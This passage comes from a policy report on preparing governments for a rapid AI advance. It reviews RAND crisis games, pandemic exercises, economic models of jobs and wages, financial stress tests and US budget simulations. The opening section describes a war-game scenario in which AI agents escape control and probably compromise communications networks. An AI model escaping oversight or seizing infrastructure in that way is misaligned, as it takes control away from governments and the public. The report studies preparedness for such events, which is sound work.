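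Communication was the other gap. Every group wanted a back channel to China that had been set up and tested before any emergency. Players in one group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems they planned to use to coordinate everything else. The other three groups apparently planned their response without raising this. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the country's recovery.

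Players said they needed a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and that the United States had not done the thinking or preparation for one.

### What a game can detect

Crisis games are good at revealing gaps in government planning, and a single game is enough to find one. If a former deputy secretary doesn't know how the government would shut down a class of machines, or whom to call in Beijing, there is probably no settled procedure, and officials can check afterward. A game may also reveal a decision that nobody is responsible for, because each player assumes it is someone else's.

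A game cannot show how likely the crisis is or how large it would be, and Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents escape because the script has them escape, so playing it repeatedly would not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Counting how many groups raised a point is only a little more informative. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a channel to China. Even if they had been a random sample of possible groups, that result would be compatible with fewer than half of all groups wanting one. If 47% did, four random groups would all want one about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

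Games also reveal some failures better than others. Authority and definition failures come up naturally, because players have to ask who may act and what the rule covers. Timing failures come up only in part, because the game ends with a recommendation to the president. It includes the time needed to decide but not the months needed to hire staff or rewrite software. Players can predict capacity and funding failures but cannot experience them, since two hours of discussion add no work to a benefits office and spend none of its budget. To find those failures, a government has to involve the people who do the work or calculate whether staff and money would run short.

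Players also don't have to pay for what they ask for. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted secure communications, a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, and backup systems for finance, food and health care, but nobody had to say which to buy first. Smith and colleagues plan to improve on this by running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied. If groups that can identify the attacker quickly still make poor decisions, better attribution is worth less than the first players thought.

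### The players and the designers

The four Robot Insurgency groups were very different from one another. In the table, principals are people who have held the most senior government posts, and analysts come from RAND and other research organisations.

| Run | Principals, current or former | Other officials, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
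| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those were in the last run. Junior analysts filled nine of the 12 seats in the third run. The behavior of a group like this is poor evidence of how a real cabinet would behave. But the points that came up in all four runs occurred to both a group of officials and a group made up almost entirely of researchers, so they are unlikely to reflect only one profession's concerns.

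RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with security responsibilities, people whom other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it leaves out most of the people who think the subject is overblown. The invitations went to the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and to the intelligence agencies. Homeland Security's absence from that list might help explain why players knew so little about which infrastructure to protect.

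The designers have even more influence. They choose the crisis, write the options that the imaginary staff present, and decide what goes wrong in the second turn. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control. Notetakers record needs that players state or imply, and RAND's analysts later decide which were important. The centre's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but the choice of subject matters at least as much.

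The proposals from each game depended on the crisis it simulated. Those in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include biological surveillance, early-warning systems and more counterintelligence. A government that had played only that game would prepare for an outbreak and might do nothing about unemployment offices. The need to find out quickly what an AI system can do comes up in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, so it is a better candidate for early spending than a proposal that comes up in only one game.

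Intelligence Rising, a game by other designers that grew out of a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, lets players explore how competition over AI might develop. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played over four years and reported that races to build AI were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align. RAND's players ran into much the same problems with China and with the company asking for help. This agreement lends some support to RAND's findings, but the Intelligence Rising findings come from its own facilitators' experience, and both games probably attract people who already worry about a race.

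### Whether rehearsal improves readiness

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe their game has exposed players to the complexity of governing AI. They may well be right, but it is unclear whether the game makes the players' governments any readier, because no AI crisis has yet allowed a fair comparison between officials who had rehearsed and officials who had not. Pandemic planning has a longer record, and Britain and the United States both rehearsed a severe flu pandemic shortly before Covid-19.

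Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic simulation, took three days in October 2016 and involved about 950 people from central and local government, the health service and other bodies. It started in week seven of an imaginary outbreak that would infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The official report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and set out 22 lessons. For example, participants doubted that social care could support the patients hospitals would have to discharge.

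Officials did make progress on legal powers. After the exercise they drafted a pandemic flu bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act that Parliament was able to pass within a week in March 2020. They made less progress on social care. That spring, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month, without testing all of them for the virus. According to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. It had paused some of the work so it could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. It also kept the report secret until October 2020, so few people outside government could ask about the other 14.

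The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had not learned enough from its exercises and had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had focused on coping with the effects of flu and had thought far too little about stopping a different virus from spreading. Cygnus could not have corrected that mistake because it started in week seven, skipping the weeks when ministers might still have contained the outbreak. Similarly, a government that prepares with a game about runaway AI agents could be just as unready for mass layoffs.

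The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 12 states, many federal agencies, and dozens of hospitals and local health departments. In its scenario, a new flu virus arrived from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. Federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge. States did not know whom to ask for equipment, and the country could not make enough masks and other supplies.

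The Department of Health and Human Services had a draft of these findings in October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. In March 2020 the government moved coordination to the Federal Emergency Management Agency mid-emergency, while states competed for masks. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, added the health department's leadership in public health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes. It cited problems going back more than a decade, including unclear roles and responsibilities.

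Crimson Contagion is weak evidence of what a government can do with a warning, because three months was too short to build factories. Cygnus is a fairer test, since officials had more than three years. They drafted a bill, which needed a few lawyers and no new money, but did not expand social care, which would have needed a great deal of money every year for an emergency that might never come. However, both exercises are famous because disaster followed, and an exercise that prevented one would probably never have led to an inquiry.

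The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results. That interval is much too long for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years. RAND's two-hour games are easy enough to repeat every few months, but an exercise on the scale of Cygnus, which can show whether a benefits office would cope, takes far longer to organise.

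## Economic models of a rapid advance: jobs, wages and financial stability

The written scenarios and crisis games mostly assumed mass layoffs. Economic models instead start with how much work AI can do and how much of it employers hand over, then calculate the effects on jobs, wages and profits. The results still depend on assumptions, but readers can change one assumption at a time to see which ones matter.

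### How a task-based model works

Most of these models treat each job as a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, an explainer from the AI company Anthropic, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation, and it may take over ordering supplies completely, which they call automation. It may also give her new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients.

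When AI makes tasks cheaper, the economy produces more with the same number of people. The effect on wages is harder to work out, because higher productivity tends to raise them but automation also needs capital, such as chips and data centres. If firms want more capital than anyone can quickly build, its owners can charge more for it, which takes away some or all of what workers would have gained.

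Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, express this as an equation. To a first approximation,

Δw ≈ m·d·a − (k/l)·Δr,

where Δw is the proportional change in the average wage compared with an economy without AI, and Δr is the change in the cost of renting capital. The share of all work that AI can affect is *m*, the share of that work in which people actually use it is *d* (diffusion), and *a* is the productivity gain each time they do, in logarithms. Capital's share of national income, *k*, is 40% at the start, and labour's share, *l*, is 60%.

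Suppose AI can affect 30% of work, people use it for 40% of that, and the gain is 0.45. AI then performs 12% of the economy's work, and m·d·a is 0.054. If capital were unlimited, the average wage would be about 5.4% higher. In the model, however, the cost of renting capital rises by about 4.5%. Two-thirds of that is 3%, so the wage rises by only 2.4%. (The exact solution is 1.9%.)

Wages can also fall if AI takes over many tasks but is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. In that case *a* is small, but firms still need a lot of capital to run the AI. Economists call this "so-so automation". An example would be an automated phone line that costs nearly as much as a receptionist.

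Wages depend on the speed of automation as well as its extent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever, but if machines eventually do everything people can, wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains the collapse. Once a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, an employer has no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs, and firms can keep making more machines.

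Other economists are less sure about that end point. The wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income, and full automation would raise output per worker but reduce labour's share. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, concludes that wages could rise or fall.

### Three paths to 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, apply their model to the United States. They divide workers into knowledge workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff), who hold 62% of jobs, and everyone else. Until 2030, AI can affect only knowledge workers' tasks because the model has no advanced robots. Knowledge workers who lose their jobs have to search for new ones, mostly in other occupations.

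All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14% of work and people use it for a tenth of that work.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
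| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Unemployment rises above its historical range somewhere between the substantial and extreme scenarios, as AI goes from doing about a fifth of knowledge work to doing about half. Korinek and colleagues don't give a more exact point. Annual US unemployment peaked at just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and at about 8% in 2020. The monthly rate reached nearly 15% in April 2020, but most of those people were on temporary layoff, whereas the jobs people lose in the extreme scenario no longer exist.

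It is less clear that wages would leave their historical range. In the model, knowledge workers' wages in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Since wages would otherwise have grown by 1.67% a year, that is a fall of about 6% from mid-2026. Real wages also fell by several percent during the inflation of 2021–23. The simultaneous rise in other workers' pay, by more than a third, would be more unusual.

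An average for all knowledge workers also hides differences in how AI affects their pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into three groups instead of two. Workers whom AI can replace compete with it on price, so their pay falls as AI improves. Pay for workers whose skills go into building AI grows faster than the economy, and everyone else's grows at the same rate as the economy. An engineer at an AI company and a claims clerk could both be knowledge workers, yet the engineer's pay could rise while the clerk's falls.

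Almost all the divergence between the three scenarios comes after 2027. A labour ministry that waited for employment figures to show which scenario it was in might not know until 2028, even if it read them correctly. If it then immediately began a two-year reform, the reform would take effect in 2030, when the extreme scenario already has three times the normal number of unemployed people.

Unemployment insurance would also run out too early. Korinek and colleagues assume that changing occupation gets harder as AI displaces more people. Under the conversion they use in their public survey, a job search that normally takes three months would take just over six in the substantial scenario and almost 13 in the extreme one. Most US states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, or about six months.

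### Lost jobs or lower pay

The model's results depend heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured well. One is how quickly employers cut knowledge workers' pay when demand for them falls. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the necessary adjustment happens within a year, but say that economists have no agreed value. They reran the extreme scenario with other speeds:

| How pay adjusts | Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | Knowledge workers' unemployment |
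|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap in a year (main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap in seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

If pay adjusted at once, millions of people would earn two-fifths less than they could have expected, and unemployment insurance would pay them nothing because they still had jobs. This is a definition failure, and a government that used unemployment as its only warning sign would miss it. The scheme would appear to be working well, with few claims, no backlog and plenty of money in the fund.

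The other uncertain number is how much the supply of capital grows when its rental cost rises. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than without AI if capital grows by 3% for every 1% increase in its rental cost, and 9.2% lower if it grows by only 1%. Korinek and colleagues chose 3% mainly because investors around the world can finance data centres, and companies can build them in a year or two. A shortage of chips or electricity would push the average wage towards the lower result.

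In these estimates, a weaker AI can be harder to cope with than a stronger one. Korinek and colleagues modelled a case in which AI was no more capable or widely used than in the substantial scenario, but it automated more, created no new tasks, and capital was scarce. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating knowledge workers would have taken 84% of that gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. A government that prepares only for the most powerful AI could therefore overlook the case in which there is the least to share out.

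### Which automation policies hold up

Korinek and colleagues don't include any policies in their model. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025), a study for RAND, tests 81 policy packages, each a different combination of incentives and disincentives for automation. The packages act on both horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, and vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do.

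Sytsma used robust decision-making, the method that Mengesha recommends for AI safety policy. The unknowns include how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how much tasks depend on one another. A computer draws thousands of combinations of these values and tests every policy package against each combination.

Robustness and regret measure how well a package performs. Robustness is the share of futures in which the package achieves the desired outcome, such as keeping growth at its historical rate without too large a rise in inequality. Regret is the difference between the package's result and the best result any package achieved in the same future.

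The two policies from the start of this report show how the measures work. Policy A scores 9 if progress stays slow and 1 after a jump, while Policy B scores 6 either way. B has a regret of 3 if progress stays slow, and A has a regret of 5 after a jump, so an official who wants to limit the worst regret chooses B. With a pass mark of 5, B passes in both futures and A in only one. With a pass mark of 8, B fails in both and A still passes if progress stays slow.

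Sytsma's results also changed with the target. Several packages could deliver moderate growth, but far fewer could deliver transformative growth, and only under particular technological conditions. All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether to encourage horizontal automation too depended mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread without help. For a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate and limit inequality, Sytsma suggests moderately restraining horizontal automation.

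This is a useful result, but it would be hard to turn into law. If a firm improves its payroll software until nobody needs to check the output, it has both improved an existing machine and eliminated a clerk's job. A tax office would have to decide which kind of automation that was, and Sytsma says researchers still need to develop measures that separate the two. The packages also cover only incentives for automation, so they can't show whether unemployment insurance or retraining would be robust. Passing in 90% of simulated futures doesn't mean a 90% chance of success, since the analyst chose which futures to simulate.

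### What financial supervisors have tested

Financial supervisors already run regular stress tests, so they are better placed than most ministries to test for the effects of AI. But their main concern has been that AI might disappoint investors, which is nearly the opposite of a capability jump.

The Bank of England is running a system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how a shock passes between banks, insurers and investment funds. The exercise models a deep recession hitting private markets, where companies borrow and raise money outside public exchanges. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the scenario includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI's development. Officials were considering turmoil caused by AI as the subject of the next exercise but had not decided by October.

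The Bank of England has good reason to worry about valuations. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said, "Everybody's priced to be a winner." According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that AI companies finance one another's purchases, which makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. The ECB thinks a fall in AI shares could hurt banks through their links with investment funds and other lenders, even if the banks own few such assets.

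Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo said at the ECB's annual meeting that "if AI overdelivers, it will impact financial stability" (Cyber Daily, *AI could disrupt the economy, regardless of whether it booms or crashes*, 2026). One likely cause is borrowers losing their jobs. Knowledge workers normally have a lower unemployment rate than other workers (2.9% against 5.4%), which makes them attractive to mortgage lenders. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, knowledge workers' unemployment rate is far higher than everyone else's.

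Suppose knowledge workers make up 80% of a bank's mortgage borrowers and total unemployment rises to 11.9%. If each group's unemployment rate rose in proportion, as a tester might assume from an ordinary recession, about 11% of the bank's borrowers would be out of work. In the extreme scenario, about 15% would be out of work, and they would take longer to find new jobs. A stress test that specified only total unemployment would therefore underestimate the bank's losses. The exercises the Bank of England has announced don't focus on this risk.

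Supervisors are also concerned about many firms and customers relying on the same few AI models. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than it could respond. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) also reports his concern about traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data. If those models respond to news in the same way, the traders might all sell at once. Both problems could arise from wider use of existing AI, without much further progress in the technology.

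The Bank of England plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test is about cyberattacks and disrupted services, so a bank could pass it and still have lent too much in mortgages to people whose jobs AI can do.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 Citrini, a small research firm, published a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028 and severely damages the wider economy. The scenario caused a panic in financial markets, although none of the job losses had happened. Asset prices can respond to a capability jump, or to the expectation of one, long before unemployment claims rise.

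In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, economist Raghuram Rajan and law student Akhil Rajan argue that the scenario is too pessimistic about speed. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. Customers also want assurance that a service is reliable, which gives established firms an advantage even when their technology is older. Lower costs can also create jobs that nobody foresaw, as when the internet made it possible to work as an influencer.

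The telephone example shows that a technology can exist for decades before it replaces the last worker. It is weaker evidence about AI because a telephone company had to install new equipment one exchange at a time, while an office can start using new software in a day. The need for reliability is probably a better reason to expect a delay with AI.

The Rajans also think Citrini was not pessimistic enough in some respects. They imagine a few AI companies pulling ahead and charging high prices. Firms still buy the AI because it lets them lay off office workers, who then compete for jobs as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants and push down wages there too. Korinek and colleagues instead predict that pay outside knowledge work would rise, by a third in the extreme scenario.

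Much of this disagreement stems from different assumptions about who gets the gains from AI. In Korinek and colleagues' model, markets are competitive, and demand for work that AI can't do, such as construction, rises as the economy gets richer. Few displaced knowledge workers manage to move into those jobs, so pay there rises. In one of the Rajans' scenarios, the AI companies keep most of the gains, which leaves little new demand for anyone else's work. The Rajans consider a second scenario more likely, in which AI companies compete, prices stay low, and other firms expand and hire.

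Governments could encourage the second version by regulating AI prices or by refusing to protect AI companies from copying. But the Rajans point out that this would reduce the profits those companies need to pay their growing debts, and ask whether a financial crisis would follow. The best policy for displaced workers could therefore cause the losses that central banks worry about. A competition authority and a central bank would probably miss this if they tested their plans separately.

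### What the models leave out

Korinek and colleagues leave out the fall in spending that cancels most of the growth in the British scenario Transformation Economy, so layoffs in their model can't cause more layoffs. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, includes a "demand bottleneck" among four scenarios in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. Its model has two types of household that spend different shares of any extra income. If income shifts from households that spend most of it to households that save most of it, firms may be able to produce far more than anyone will buy.

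Task-based models also tend to ignore how people work together. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people differ in what they are good at, while copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses. A well-chosen team of people can therefore beat an AI that is more competent than any of its members. If many firms work like this, AI will replace fewer people than a count of the tasks it can do would suggest.

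The largest gap in these models is the speed of adjustment. Policymakers would like a model to predict how AI will spread through the economy, but Korinek and colleagues have to choose this in advance. They also assume that a displaced worker who finds a job in a new occupation immediately earns the full wage there, although studies of past layoffs typically find losses of 10–20%. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, goes further and assumes there are no major transition costs. In that model, an economy that allows autonomous AI agents is about 3.6 times as large by 2045 as one that restricts AI to assistive tools. That figure is of little help to ministers in managing the first five years. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list the dynamics of the transition as one of nine major challenges for economists.

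These gaps bias the results in different directions. Some economists who reviewed an early draft of Korinek and colleagues' work questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research adds only 0.6% to the economy's stock of ideas by 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, so by their forecast even the extreme scenario could be too mild.

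Korinek and colleagues' scenarios include no government action, and officials can test only some policies by changing the model's settings. For example, a law reserving certain tasks for people would lower *d*, and anyone can enter a lower value to see the effect on wages and output. But there is no setting for extending unemployment insurance. In the model, unemployed people's spending doesn't affect hiring, and their benefits don't change how hard they search for work.

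## Budget simulations: tax revenue, debt and welfare spending

When a firm replaces an employee with AI, the government loses the income and payroll taxes on her wages. In the United States, payroll tax helps fund Social Security (mainly state pensions) and Medicare (mainly health insurance for older people). The government may also have to pay her unemployment insurance. But it collects some tax from whoever ends up with the money the firm saves. Budget simulations add up these gains and losses for a whole country.

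### How much revenue comes from wages

Individual income tax provides about 49% of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about 36%, according to congressional figures in Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026). Corporate tax provides about 6%, according to Treasury figures that Fortune (2026) reports.

RAND researchers have given two figures for how much government revenue depends on labour. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, say that 84% of revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes, which they describe as taxes on labour income. Three months later, Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, put labour's contribution at about two-thirds.

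The difference probably arises because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest, capital gains and the profits of many small businesses. If payroll taxes provide 36% of revenue and labour provides 67%, then wages account for about 31 of the 49 points of income tax and other income for the remaining 18. Brookings puts labour's contribution at three-quarters, using 2023 data, so the split is uncertain. Two-thirds is a better basis than 84% for estimating the revenue lost to layoffs, because tax would still be owed on non-wage income such as rent.

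If AI eliminated a tenth of all wages and nothing else changed, the federal government would lose about 6.7% of its revenue, or $350 billion of the roughly $5.2 trillion it collected in the 2025 fiscal year. Corporate tax receipts would have to more than double to replace that. If a tenth of the labour force, about 17 million people, claimed $450 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, the payments would cost another $200 billion. They would end after half a year, but the lost revenue would not return until people found work.

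The loss would be larger if the jobs that disappeared were well paid. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. People in these jobs pay more tax than average, both in dollars and as a share of income.

### What happens to revenue if AI replaces workers

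Price and Suresh simulated four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies sell AI at monopoly prices or at roughly what it costs to run. They also considered two scales of displacement, a hypothetical extreme in which AI replaces all human labour and a transition in which it displaces 10% of the workforce.

Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers look for new jobs and find ones with similar pay. If they don't find jobs, they also have less to spend, which reduces other firms' sales and the federal and state taxes those firms pay.

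With monopoly pricing, most of the wages that AI replaces become profit. Price and Suresh conclude that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. The official top rates make the gap look smaller. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists 37% on labour income, 21% on corporate profit and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. If a company paid the full 21% and a top-bracket shareholder then paid 23.8% on the rest, tax would take about 40% of the original profit. But shareholders owe nothing on a gain until they sell, retirement accounts and charitable endowments pay little or no tax, and companies can deduct the cost of new equipment immediately.

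Cheap AI could reduce revenue even more. Suppose a firm charges $500 to prepare a tax return, of which $400 goes to wages and $100 is profit. Suppose also that the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of profit, in line with Price and Suresh's two-to-one ratio, and that AI can do the job for $20.

| Who prepares the return | Price | Wages | Profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | $500 | $400 | $100 | $135 |
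| AI, at a monopoly price | $500 | $0 | $480 | $72 |
| AI, at cost | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

(The example ignores tax on the companies that supply the AI's chips and electricity.) In the last case the customer saves $480. If she spends it on a new fence, the government can tax the builder's wages instead. Price and Suresh worry that prices might fall in many industries at once. Dollar incomes and profits would then shrink, and tax receipts with them, even if the country produced as much as before. The government's debt would stay the same. US federal debt is now about 101% of gross domestic product (GDP), and a 10% fall in dollar GDP would raise it to 112% without any new borrowing.

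This deflation is less certain than the monopoly result, because a central bank would try to stop prices from falling. Price and Suresh suggest that monetary or fiscal measures could help but warn that these measures might add to the debt.

### Thirty years of faster growth

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from more hopeful assumptions. It estimates federal debt after 30 years if Congress changes nothing, in four scenarios where AI makes the US economy grow faster. Its baseline is the latest long-term projection from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in which debt rises to 175% of GDP. The CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, and each of the four scenarios adds at least another 0.5 points a year.

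| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the CBO projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39% of GDP |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | −49% of GDP |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | −49% of GDP |
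| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | −49% of GDP |

Dynan explains in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How AI Might Impact the Economy* that debt still ends up higher than today in every scenario, at about 135% of GDP in the first and 125% in the others.

Higher tax revenue accounts for only two of the 39 points in the first scenario. Another seven come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to the economy, although higher interest rates cancel part of that gain. The other 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy.

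A new retiree's Social Security benefit depends on past wages, but after that it rises only with prices. Over the 20 years after someone retires in 2036, the extra growth would add about 10% to workers' incomes but would not raise her pension. Higher incomes would also mean that fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for defence, research, transport and other programmes, would fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

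Dynan and colleagues suspect that much of this saving would not materialize, because Congress has kept revenue and most types of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. If all government spending except interest grew as fast as the economy, only about nine of the 39 points would remain. The forecast improvement in the debt therefore depends partly on voters accepting pensions and public services that fall steadily behind private incomes.

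Debt falls further when the rich get all the gains because they pay higher tax rates. Federal taxes take an average of 25.9% of income from the richest fifth of households, compared with 20.6% from all households. The extra revenue outweighs the cost of keeping more people on Medicaid.

In the fourth scenario, productivity grows by twice as much extra as in the second, yet debt falls by the same amount, because the extra income all goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax rate on that income as follows:

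- New investments that earn just enough to be worth making pay about 10%. The rate on equipment alone is only 6%.
- Existing assets and unusually high profits pay about 28%, which combines the 21% corporate rate with an effective 9% on capital gains.
- Half the income is of each kind, which gives an average of 19%. An allowance for tax evasion brings this down to 15%.

If the extra labour and capital income went to the richest fifth instead, and they paid their usual 25.9% in tax, debt would fall by 94% of GDP. The fiscal effect of AI therefore depends about as much on who receives the gains as on how large they are.

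### Whether growth or displacement comes first

Price and Suresh expect AI to damage public finances, and Dynan and colleagues expect it to help. Much of the disagreement comes down to how much extra output the country gets for each job it loses. At Dynan and colleagues' tax rates, a dollar of lost wages costs the government 25.9 cents and a new dollar of capital income brings in 15 cents, so capital income has to grow by $1.73 for every dollar of lost wages to keep revenue level. In the fourth scenario it grows by much more, since GDP ends up 35% higher. But if a firm uses AI only to do the same work with fewer people, its profit can't rise by more than the wages it saves, so revenue falls.

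Dynan and colleagues also leave out the change in tax revenue when displaced workers' wages become capital income. They say the effect might be small, for example if most of those workers are low-paid. RAND's researchers expect AI to replace many highly paid workers. If that happens, Dynan and colleagues' debt figures are too optimistic.

The two studies also differ on how fast jobs disappear. Dynan and colleagues assume a moderate pace and say that faster change would be more disruptive. Even their worst scenario adds only two points to the unemployment rate, spread over three decades. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment rises by about eight points before 2030. Dynan and colleagues also assume that extra investment or longer hours make up for the lost work, and they leave out any shortage of consumer demand. Their study is useful for thinking about pensions in the 2050s,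 but much less so for the budget in the second year of a capability jump.

Economic growth from AI would probably not replace the revenue lost from falling wages quickly enough. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could raise annual federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, and by less if more of the income goes to capital (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). That is less than the $350 billion the government would lose if a tenth of all wages disappeared.

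If a funding failure happens in the United States, it will probably happen in the states first. The federal government could borrow to cover a budget gap for several years, but state governments mostly can't, because their own rules keep their operating budgets close to balance. States also run unemployment insurance, so a sudden wave of layoffs would reduce their tax receipts just as claims rose. They would have to cut other services or raise taxes within a year or so.

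Some analysts think these worries are overblown. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that generally opposes new taxes on technology, argues that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. It considers this very unlikely because displaced workers have always moved into new occupations. That is a reasonable argument about the long run, but it doesn't rule out several bad years. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) also argues that AI is unlikely to raise unemployment permanently, but estimates that the costs of displacement could absorb 15–40% of the new revenue AI generates.

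### The cost of replacing lost incomes

None of these figures includes the cost of a new welfare programme. Price and Suresh recommend planning one in case labour income falls sharply, possibly a universal basic income, which pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. It is also about as much as the government collects in revenue, which would be falling at the time.

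A smaller programme could exclude people who still had jobs. It would cost much less, but officials would have to check everyone's income and employment, which a universal payment doesn't require. Agencies might not be able to handle that many checks. Layoffs could also add to health spending, because many Americans get their insurance through their employer. Dynan and colleagues expect pressure to expand public insurance if many people lose cover.

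### Official forecasts outside the United States

Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), devotes a box in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2026) to how AI might affect tax receipts and labour's share of income. The report's main scenarios cover the next 50 years and deal with pressures such as an ageing population. Like Dynan and colleagues' study, a projection that long is not designed to show whether receipts would hold up over the next two budgets.

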